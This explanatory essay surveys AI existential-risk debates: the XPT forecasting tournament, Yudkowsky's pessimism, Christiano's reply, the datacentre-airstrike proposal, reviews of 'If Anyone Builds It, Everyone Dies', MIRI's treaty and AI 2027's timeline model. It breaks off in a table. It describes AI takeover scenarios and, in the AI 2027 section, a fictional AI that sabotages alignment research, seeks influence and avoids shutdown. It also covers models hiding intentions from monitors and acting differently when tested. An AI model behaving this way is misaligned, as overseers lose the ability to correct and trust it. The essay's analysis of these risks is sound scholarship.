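In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether a wider group would agree with such estimates. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other risks, and 89 *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually good at predicting events up to about two years ahead. From June to October the participants made forecasts, argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked until then, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would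 say.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. It did not cover permanent collapse with more survivors, so its figures leave out part of what Ord estimated. These were the median forecasts for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
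| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

As in the invented example, the superforecasters' ranking depended on the number of deaths. They thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to kill almost everyone. The experts thought AI was the more likely cause of either outcome, though only 13 of them were nuclear specialists.

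The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that participants disagreed about which past events to count. Some counted no nuclear catastrophes in 77 years, while others counted one or two hostile uses of the bomb, and one team found that such choices changed the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some used the "rule of three", by which an event that has not happened in $n$ years probably has a yearly chance of no more than $3/n$. With $n = 77$, that limit is 3.9 per cent a year. At that upper limit, a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95 per cent likely, so the record rules out very little. Participants also disagreed about nuclear winter. Some feared that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would. One team noted that most of the research came from people who had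 campaigned for arms control, but could not tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the other way round.

Hardly anyone changed their mind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that general views about the world's fragility influenced all the answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because the outcome was too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The experts were not a neutral sample, since about 42 per cent had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

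The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve, but it does not show whether powerful AI will kill people. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their estimates of existential risk.

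A follow-up study brought together 22 people with extreme views on AI. The worried half put the risk by 2100 at 25 per cent and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent. Ezra Karger, who helped to run both projects, said in *#200* of the same podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but barely changed their minds. They also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030, but the best one was expected to narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points by only one. Yet both sides thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since the worried group put the chance of a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30.

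### How much future people count

Parfit's comparison assumes that it is bad if people who could have existed never do. Many philosophers disagree. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction would still be terrible because 8 billion people would die, but the last 80 million deaths would matter no more than any others.

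Parfit answered this with an example. Suppose a government chooses an energy policy that will make life miserable in 200 years. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer would not have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy is not worse for any of them, yet it seems clearly wrong. The example shows that we have to care about people whose identities depend on our choices, but people will exist in that future whichever policy the government chooses. Someone can accept this example and still see no reason to make sure that there are more people.

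This dispute matters less than it seems for anyone who accepts Ord's probabilities. If losing control of AI means that everyone dies, a 10 per cent risk is 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. A 5 per cent risk of a war that kills 3 billion people is 150 million expected deaths. AI comes first on both measures unless its risk of extinction is below about 1.9 per cent. How much one values future people affects the ranking mainly for those who think AI is fairly safe. Ord avoided multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous populations, and preferred to point out that extinction would destroy every tradition people have tried to protect.

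Concern for people alive today can also favour haste. Bostrom noted that if a good posthuman world should include as many of them as possible, even a safe transition would be an existential disaster if it took eighty years, since nearly all of them would be dead. He left the problem unsolved. About 55 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would end ageing and disease at once, delaying it by ten years would mean up to 550 million more deaths. To make up for that, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.01 under maxipok. The case for slowing AI down therefore usually depends on a high estimate of the danger, strong concern for future generations or doubt that cures would come so quickly.

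### Probabilities for something that can happen only once

The twenty-first century happens only once, so nobody can check "1 in 10" by counting how often such centuries end in catastrophe. A commenter on Aird's post thought it meaningless to call a single estimate of this kind accurate. One can test whether events a forecaster calls 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time, but Ord's table has too few entries for this test, and most are too unlikely or too far in the future.

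Ord answered that he would have found it almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks and describe them only in adjectives. A "serious" risk might mean one in a million to one reader and one in ten to another. This is a good reason to publish numbers, but it doesn't show that they are right. The obvious way to test the people who produce them is to check their record on short-term questions, which so far has not favoured either side.

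Estimates can also depend more on how a question is worded than on what the respondent knows. In a public survey run alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it.

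The estimates in Ord's table also rest on very different kinds of evidence. For asteroids, astronomers have found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth objects between one and ten kilometres across. For natural risks as a whole, the evidence is how long humans have survived, since a species facing a 1 per cent chance of extinction every century would have only about two chances in a billion of lasting 2,000 centuries. The AI estimate rests on a chain of two judgements. It would be a mistake to ignore AI for that reason, but new evidence should change the AI estimate far more easily than the asteroid one.

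### Risks that make other risks worse

The dangers listed separately in the table can affect one another. Maheshwari, in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, points out that a pandemic too mild to end civilisation might still help to do so in combination with other disasters. Ord agreed that dangers interact, and treated war between great powers as a *risk factor*, something that raises the chance of other catastrophes. A war might lead governments to build engineered diseases, for example, or to rush out AI they do not understand. He thought such wars contributed more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century, at least ten times his figure for nuclear war alone. The worried group in the follow-up study named a long war between major powers among the events that would most change their estimate of the danger from AI.

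Ord believed that peace matters a great deal, but someone who reads only his nuclear estimate could therefore conclude that it hardly does. In *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024), he judged that nuclear risk had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The estimates also don't measure how much anyone can do about each danger or how many people are already trying. Both groups in the tournament gave the largest share to AI when asked how to spend an extra $10,000. But when asked at the end how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters gave the most to preventing nuclear war.

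## From "Death with Dignity" to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2022 to 2025)

By Ord's estimates, humanity would probably survive the invention of superintelligence. Yudkowsky had once put the chance of survival at around 50 per cent, and had worked himself to exhaustion while it seemed that high. On 1 April 2022 he wrote on LessWrong that survival was no longer realistically attainable, and that people should help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". MIRI had not worked out how to align a superintelligence, and he did not think anyone else was about to. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had written in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed.

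### A serious post on April Fool's Day

Yudkowsky titled the post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" and ended it with an imaginary reader asking whether it was an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" he answered, calling it a preview of what he might need to say later. He wanted readers who would panic to be able to take it as a joke. He and Soares later endorsed an explanation that only the title and this answer were jokes. MIRI had not adopted such a strategy, but the pessimism was real, and Yudkowsky had used the same language in a published conversation the previous November.

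He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the chance of survival is $s$, the odds are $s/(1-s)$, and each doubling of the odds is worth one bit of dignity. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is worth about as much as going from 33 to 50 per cent, although the second change saves far more lives on average. The scale suits people who contribute to a joint effort, because later gains depend on earlier ones. Ten doublings raise the chance from 0.1 per cent to about 50, and the tenth adds so much only because nine came before it.

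Yudkowsky also warned readers against desperate schemes. He wrote that people who assume something improbable because their plan needs it tend to do so again at the next piece of bad news, and soon they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. He saw no reason to abandon ordinary ethics, because he thought no extreme and unethical act would save the world.

One of the most popular replies said the attitude amounted to giving up. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish objected that the phrase was depressing and would not help him raise the odds. In card games, "outs" are the few draws that could still win a losing hand. Ladish was willing to assume that Yudkowsky was right about the danger, but disagreed with him about motivation.

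### The reasons in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky gave his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than forty points. He set a low bar for success, saying he would accept a powerful AI that did one enormous and useful job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think alignment was impossible. He guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But he expected humanity to run out of time before discovering what such a textbook would contain.

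He still thought most of the danger came from having no second attempt, and he now wrote of the *first critical try*, the first time an AI is able to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Waiting does not help much, he argued, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. He wrote that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to.

A careful developer would therefore have to use its AI for a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the specialised chips that AI runs on. He said he did not advocate this and meant it only to show how much power a pivotal act requires. An AI capable of such an act could also kill everyone, so a developer could not rely on the AI being too weak to do harm.

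The technical points explain why he expected such an AI to have the wrong goals. Developers cannot safely train it in situations where it could really kill them, so they must train it on harmless tasks and hope its good conduct carries over. Yudkowsky thought its abilities would carry over much better than its conduct. His main example was human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but did not stop them from inventing contraception.

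Training also acts on an AI's behavior, and an AI that meant to betray its makers would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. Nobody knew how to read its intentions from the numbers inside it. If developers trained it against a detector of hostile thoughts, they would partly be teaching it to hide them. British investigators encountered a mild form of this problem in 2026, when they could not tell how much of the newer models' better behavior came from the models suspecting they were being tested.

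His end-of-the-world scenario still involved nanotechnology. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins, which gives it a microscopic factory that builds the weapons. In 1999 he had expected people to build such weapons and had hoped that AI would arrive first.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that there was a good chance AI would deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, and that this was much more likely than people destroying themselves with physical technologies. He also agreed that the change might take months or years instead of decades, that no existing plan was likely to work without extensive revision, and that companies would be able to sell valuable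 products without solving alignment.

Christiano accepted that there would be a first critical try, but he thought Yudkowsky often moved from that claim to the separate claim that earlier experiments teach nothing about alignment. Researchers can build small models of deception and test methods on them. Christiano thought the difficulty was that nothing forces a company to do this before it goes ahead, which makes the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for science.

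He also expected weaker AI systems to change the world first. By the time one system could overpower everyone with nanotechnology, weaker ones would already have sped up research enormously, including alignment research, or killed people in "more boring ways". He did not think a single pivotal act was needed, and he thought governments would rightly treat a company planning one as a threat to their existence.

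Christiano preferred to compare AI training to animal breeding rather than evolution, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought that if people had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, they would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail for minds far beyond that range. Neither comparison can settle how a trained AI will behave, but breeding, unlike evolution, involves a trainer who notices problems.

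Christiano's strongest criticism was of Yudkowsky's confidence. He wrote that MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that would let people shut it down was weak evidence that the problem was hard, because MIRI would also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. He listed two of Yudkowsky's bad predictions, that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson and that a small group would build advanced AI. Events since 2022 have fit Christiano's expected sequence better than Yudkowsky's, since AI already does a growing share of AI research and no system has suddenly pulled far ahead of the rest, but it is still unclear whether the extra time is enough.

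### Accepting a risk of nuclear war

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March he wrote in TIME that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions.

He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States should, he wrote, shut down the big computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as training methods become more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that preventing extinction by AI should rank above preventing "a full nuclear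 exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such a war to reduce the risk of large training runs.

The proposal is a choice between probabilities. Let $p$ be the chance that the datacentre would lead to human extinction, $e$ the share of that danger a strike would remove, and $w$ the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war that would not otherwise happen. If extinction kills 8 billion people and the war kills 3 billion, the strike saves lives on average when

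$$8pe > 3w.$$

The table gives the highest chance of war at which the strike would still be worthwhile.

| Chance that the datacentre leads to extinction | If a strike removes all the danger | If it removes a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 27% | 6.7% |
| 50% | Any chance, even certainty | 33% |
| 95% | Any chance, even certainty | 63% |

Anyone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should accept a strike that was certain to start a nuclear war, if it would end the danger. Readers of the LessWrong copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, saw that the argument depended heavily on $p$. One thought that nearly everybody would call the proposal deranged at a risk of 1 per cent and support it at 50 per cent or more. Another replied that 1 per cent of 8 billion is 80 million people. The second reader has a point, but a single strike would probably remove far less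 than all the danger, because the country could rebuild its cluster or hide the next one. Counting future generations strengthens the case for a strike, provided that survivors of the war would recover.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his own policy would likely cause. Other critics said he was calling for violence.

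He answered both charges in notes dated 30 and 31 March. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He thought it more honest to admit this. But he distinguished lawful force by states from violence by individuals, which he did not endorse. He also denied proposing nuclear strikes. He meant conventional attacks on datacentres, even when the owner was a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, and he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted states to announce the policy in advance because he thought unclear intentions had helped to start both world wars.

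The reply refutes the claim that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons to bomb countries, but not *Vice*'s headline. His estimate and his ranking of nuclear war against superintelligence do imply that he would prefer nuclear war. "Treaty enforcement" is also a generous description of attacking countries that never signed. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that such a policy would be extraordinary. His precedent was Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and his critics were worried about attacks on countries that do, so the precedent does little to answer them.

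### Shulman and Armstrong on arms races

Twelve years earlier, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Stuart Armstrong had compared an AI race with the nuclear one in a short paper on intelligence explosions. They argued that a small lead in nuclear weapons had not been decisive, but that a lead of a few months in self-improving AI might leave rivals several generations of technology behind. The leader might then be able to disarm even nuclear-armed states safely. That gives every government a reason to hurry for benefits that only one country can win, at the risk of an accident that threatens all of them. The governments that worry least about accidents are the most likely to be ahead.

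For the same reasons, they thought, states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. But AI would be harder to control, because nuclear programmes need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor those people and computers very intrusively. Sanctions might also come too late, because a cheat who secretly completed an intelligence explosion could ignore them.

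Their paper supports Yudkowsky's view that a treaty needs enforcement before a violation succeeds. It also exposes a weakness in his airstrike policy, which requires governments to know what a foreign datacentre is doing. A mistaken strike carries the full risk of war without preventing anything. But a race may also lead to war if a nuclear power fears that a rival's AI will soon disarm it. The $w$ in the inequality should therefore be the risk of war with a strike minus the risk of war if the race continues, and nobody has a good estimate of either risk.

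Shulman and Armstrong were much more hopeful about alignment. They thought people could very probably avoid the danger with plenty of time and a careful, centralised effort. They also suggested that early AI might help enforce safety rules, an idea that resembles Yudkowsky's pivotal act.

### The argument of the book

In 2023, Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, and wrote, "I expect that we all die." In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that public communication and policy had replaced research as its top priority. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop AI development for a very long time.

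*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025 as part of that effort. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening." The book's thesis, as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, is conditional on any group building a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", with anything like the present understanding of AI.

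*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that companies grow AI instead of designing it, adjusting enormous numbers of values until the system performs well, and that nobody understands how the result works. As such systems become more capable, they come to want things, meaning that they steer persistently towards certain outcomes. Because trainers can select only for behaviour, what the AI ends up wanting will be strange and unintended. A world full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to satisfy strange wants, so the AI will not preserve one, and if it is superintelligent it will win any conflict. Three chapters tell a fictional story of how this might happen, again with molecular machines. The book then argues that current safety plans will fail, chiefly because "humanity only gets one shot at the real test", and concludes that the only remedy left is to stop development.

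Most of these steps were in *AGI Ruin*, and several date from before 2008. The book adds evidence from modern chatbots. Nobody had trained them to encourage people's delusions, for instance, yet some still did so after companies tried to make them flatter users less.

### What reviewers made of it

Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent rationalist blogger, thought *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was the best long explanation of why everyone would die. In *Book Review*, he wrote that his only change would have been to add "probably" before "dies". In Transformer's *Book Review*, the reviewer hoped the book would be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a more mixed review on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the first two parts as the best introduction to the danger for general readers and suggested skipping the last. The reviewer was unpersuaded because they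 thought there would be many chances to reduce the risk between present AI and superintelligence.

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* made the most thorough case against the book from inside the movement. Collier worries about superintelligence too, but thinks the argument depends on AI leaping from below human ability to far above it, which the book covers in two sentences of its introduction. If progress is continuous, people will have more than one chance to get it right. She also points out that Yudkowsky's reasons have changed while his conclusion has not. In 2006 he expected programmers to write AI by hand and thought its values would change as it rewrote itself. Now companies grow AI, and the book presents this as the reason its values will be alien. Yet they grow it from human writing, and so far the motives behind its failures have been fairly familiar.

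Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not depend on a leap. He is partly right, because even gradual progress would lead to a first critical try. But gradual progress would also let researchers study systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one. Anyone almost certain of failure has to believe that such study will hardly help, and the book's comparison of today's researchers to alchemists does not establish that.

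Others attacked particular steps in the book's argument. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* accepts that the comparison with evolution helps readers imagine the danger, but finds it indecisive because the book says little about how evolution differs from training. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must want anything. In a later note, its reviewer moved some way towards their view after an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74 per cent of the time when a bad grade meant punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3 per cent of the time when a good grade meant punishment. This looks like a preference that overrides the assigned task, which is evidence that capable AIs will want things. It is poor evidence that those wants will be alien, since reluctance to get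 someone punished is a very human motive.

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentioned Yudkowsky's old nanotechnology forecast but warned that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

### Whether a chain of steps can support 95 per cent

Soares told Sigal Samuel of *Vox*, for *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, that the chance of extinction was "above 95 percent". He disliked even the word "risk", and said that people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk". Samuel reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5 per cent, while the philosopher Émile Torres cites him as saying above 95. Survival is ten times less likely at 99.5 per cent than at 95. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios'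 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

In Lawfare, Jakub Kraus called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If extinction requires a bad answer to all three, someone who is 90 per cent sure of each bad answer, given the ones before it, should be only 73 per cent sure of extinction. To reach 95 per cent, they would need to be about 98.3 per cent sure of each, and to reach 99.5 per cent, about 99.8 per cent.

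That calculation favours the sceptics because it makes extinction the outcome for which everything has to go one way. Yudkowsky sees survival like that. A rocket flies only if every part works, and if survival needs five separate successes with an even chance of each, it has a probability of

$$0.5^{5} \approx 0.03.$$

Christiano made the opposite point, that hopes can also be alternatives. Alignment might prove easier than expected, or AI might help to solve it, or an early failure might frighten people into taking more care. Five independent hopes with only a 5 per cent chance each would give

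$$1 - 0.95^{5} \approx 0.23,$$

which is far too much for Soares's estimate. The number of steps therefore settles nothing until people agree whether survival needs all of them or any one.

The question of who would win a conflict is less disputed than the other two. Christiano agreed that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful unaligned AI were already running. But some people might survive losing control if the AI cared even slightly about them. Being 95 per cent sure that everyone dies requires strong evidence that training cannot produce even that much concern, and that nothing people learn from weaker systems will change the result. The example of evolution and the failures of present chatbots, which developers have often been able to reduce, are too weak to support that confidence.

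Doubt about the book's whole picture of AI lowers the chance of extinction further. Let $c$ be the chance that the picture is right, and suppose that extinction is certain if it is and has Ord's probability of 10 per cent if it is not. The overall chance of extinction is then $0.9c + 0.1$, which reaches 95 per cent only if $c$ is about 94 per cent, and 99.5 per cent only if $c$ is about 99.4 per cent. Yudkowsky was once confident that AI would work out what was right and do it, and he has since abandoned that view, so 99.4 per cent is very hard to justify.

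The words "anything remotely like current techniques" make the book's claim easier to defend, because the claim doesn't apply if researchers learn much more about alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. This brings it closer to the position of Christiano, who also thought that no plan of 2022 was likely to work unchanged. But it also makes the claim less useful as a forecast, which has to include the chance that people learn in time.

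### The treaty

A much lower estimate could still justify a halt, and MIRI has argued for one on that basis. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while letting people keep using existing AI. In the introduction, MIRI asks what governments should do even if the risk of extinction were "only" 10 per cent.

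The book suggests international monitoring for anyone with more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. These chips are meant for datacentres, not home computers, and one cost about $30,000 in mid-2025. Collier reports that more mainstream safety organisations consider policies like this impossible to carry out and ruinous for the world economy. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also offer *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They present it as an illustration and say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

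The version of the treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, has fifteen articles and measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It requires monitoring of runs above $10^{22}$ operations and bans runs above $10^{24}$, or above $10^{23}$ if they further train an existing model. If each chip performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, eight chips would take about five weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and ten years to reach the $10^{24}$ limit. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4's training used roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, twenty times that limit, so the treaty would forbid companies to train even another model of that size. The limits would also have to fall over time, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, because better methods get more from the same computing power.

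The draft treaty is milder than Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* towards countries that refuse to sign. Its first article, which follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, forbids signatories to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. Signatories must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop countries outside the treaty, which leaves room for an airstrike but does not require any state to order one. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

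## AI 2027 (2025): a forecast with dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, five months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Unlike the book's thesis, which has no date, the five writers' story dates almost everything. It describes month by month how an American company might build superintelligence by December 2027, and what might happen next.

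Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the scenario. In an earlier scenario, written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, he predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. Of his co-authors, Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen had done research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten rewrote their drafts to make them more fun to read.

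### The story

A fictional company called OpenBrain, which stands for whichever company is ahead, uses its AI models to speed up its own research. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI projects into one, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes code better than any human engineer. Over the summer American officials worry that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. They ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres, and diplomats discuss what an arms control treaty would look like.

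Agent-4 arrives in September. It is better at AI research than any person, but it is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it, so its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. The safety team finds suggestive evidence of misalignment. For instance, Agent-4 does better on some alignment work when the researchers add random noise to its thinking, as if it had been using its full ability to sabotage that work. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while the Chinese project is two months behind.

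The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, superintelligence arrives in December, and in 2030 the AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee takes Agent-4 out of use and OpenBrain builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, but in practice only a very small group holds it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending to show how things could go better from roughly the same starting point, and said that neither was a recommendation.

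### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their *modal* year, the most likely one, and that their *medians*, the dates by which they thought superhuman AI was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later.

A forecast's most likely year and its median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 per cent thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 is only 30 per cent.

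Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the group began writing and had moved to 2028 by the time it published. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast. That description was honest, but it appeared in a blog post, while the year 2027 was in the scenario's title.

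### How they calculated the date

The calculation starts from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. AI's *time horizon* at 80 per cent reliability is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes four times out of five. By METR's count, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the horizon is now $H_0$, the doubling time is $d$ and full automation of coding needs a horizon of $H^{*}$, then the wait is

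$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H^{*}}{H_0}\right).$$

The best models reached a horizon of three hours in April 2026. That month Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon needed was one year of work, or about 2,000 hours, which is 9.4 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, models would reach it in the middle of 2029. At seven months per doubling, they would reach it in the second half of 2031. The forecast also allowed extra time because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

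Kokotajlo and colleagues next estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, using a *progress multiplier*. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which they think account for about half of AI progress, with more computing power accounting for the rest. In the story, the multiplier rises from 3 in January 2027 to 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. If each value holds until the next, OpenBrain completes more than nine years of ordinary algorithmic research in nine months.

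To get dates, they estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time according to the multiplier. A gap of four years takes one year at a multiplier of 4 and about five months at 10. This gave a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. They thought progress between these milestones could plausibly be five times faster or slower. The later dates also depend on the coder arriving on time. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timelines forecast, expected the coder to take about three times as long to arrive (FutureSearch, 2025).

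### The argument about the curve

The formula above assumes a constant doubling time, which makes it hard to get a superhuman coder by March 2027. The forecast relied on a good chance that each doubling would be quicker than the last. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

A made-up case shows the difficulty. Let the first doubling take four months and each later one 10 per cent less time than the last. Then even infinitely many doublings take only

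$$4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + \dots = \frac{4}{1-0.9} = 40 \text{ months}.$$

An AI that starts at three hours reaches 2,000 hours in about 25 months. One that starts at three *seconds*, which is 3,600 times worse, gets there in about 36. With a constant doubling time, the weaker AI would be almost four years behind instead of eleven months. So on this curve, the arrival date depends mostly on the assumption of acceleration and hardly at all on how good AI is today.

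Assuming some acceleration is reasonable. Somebody who can manage a five-year project can probably manage a ten-year one, and an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. But that only means the curve must bend upwards eventually, and the data could not show that it was about to. *The practical value of flawed models* approves of titotal's critique and describes an earlier experiment with the forecast's code that set the chance of such acceleration to roughly zero. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, though, says that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data, and objects to the word "bad" in the critique's title.

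Lifland replied that the model was still the least bad available, and that publishing it let people like titotal find the faults. The group then fixed some of them. In July 2025 it released changes that pushed the model's median back by a year and a half. In December it replaced a graph in the scenario because the model had never actually produced the curve on it.

By August 2026 the group had mostly moved on from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that the method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If $u$ is today's uplift and $u - 1$ keeps doubling every $d$ months, uplift reaches $u^{*}$ after

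$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^{*}-1}{u-1}\right).$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, which put the date 21 months away, in May 2028. This version has no built-in explosion and its inputs are meaningful, but people's estimates of the current uplift vary widely.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Date of full coding automation |
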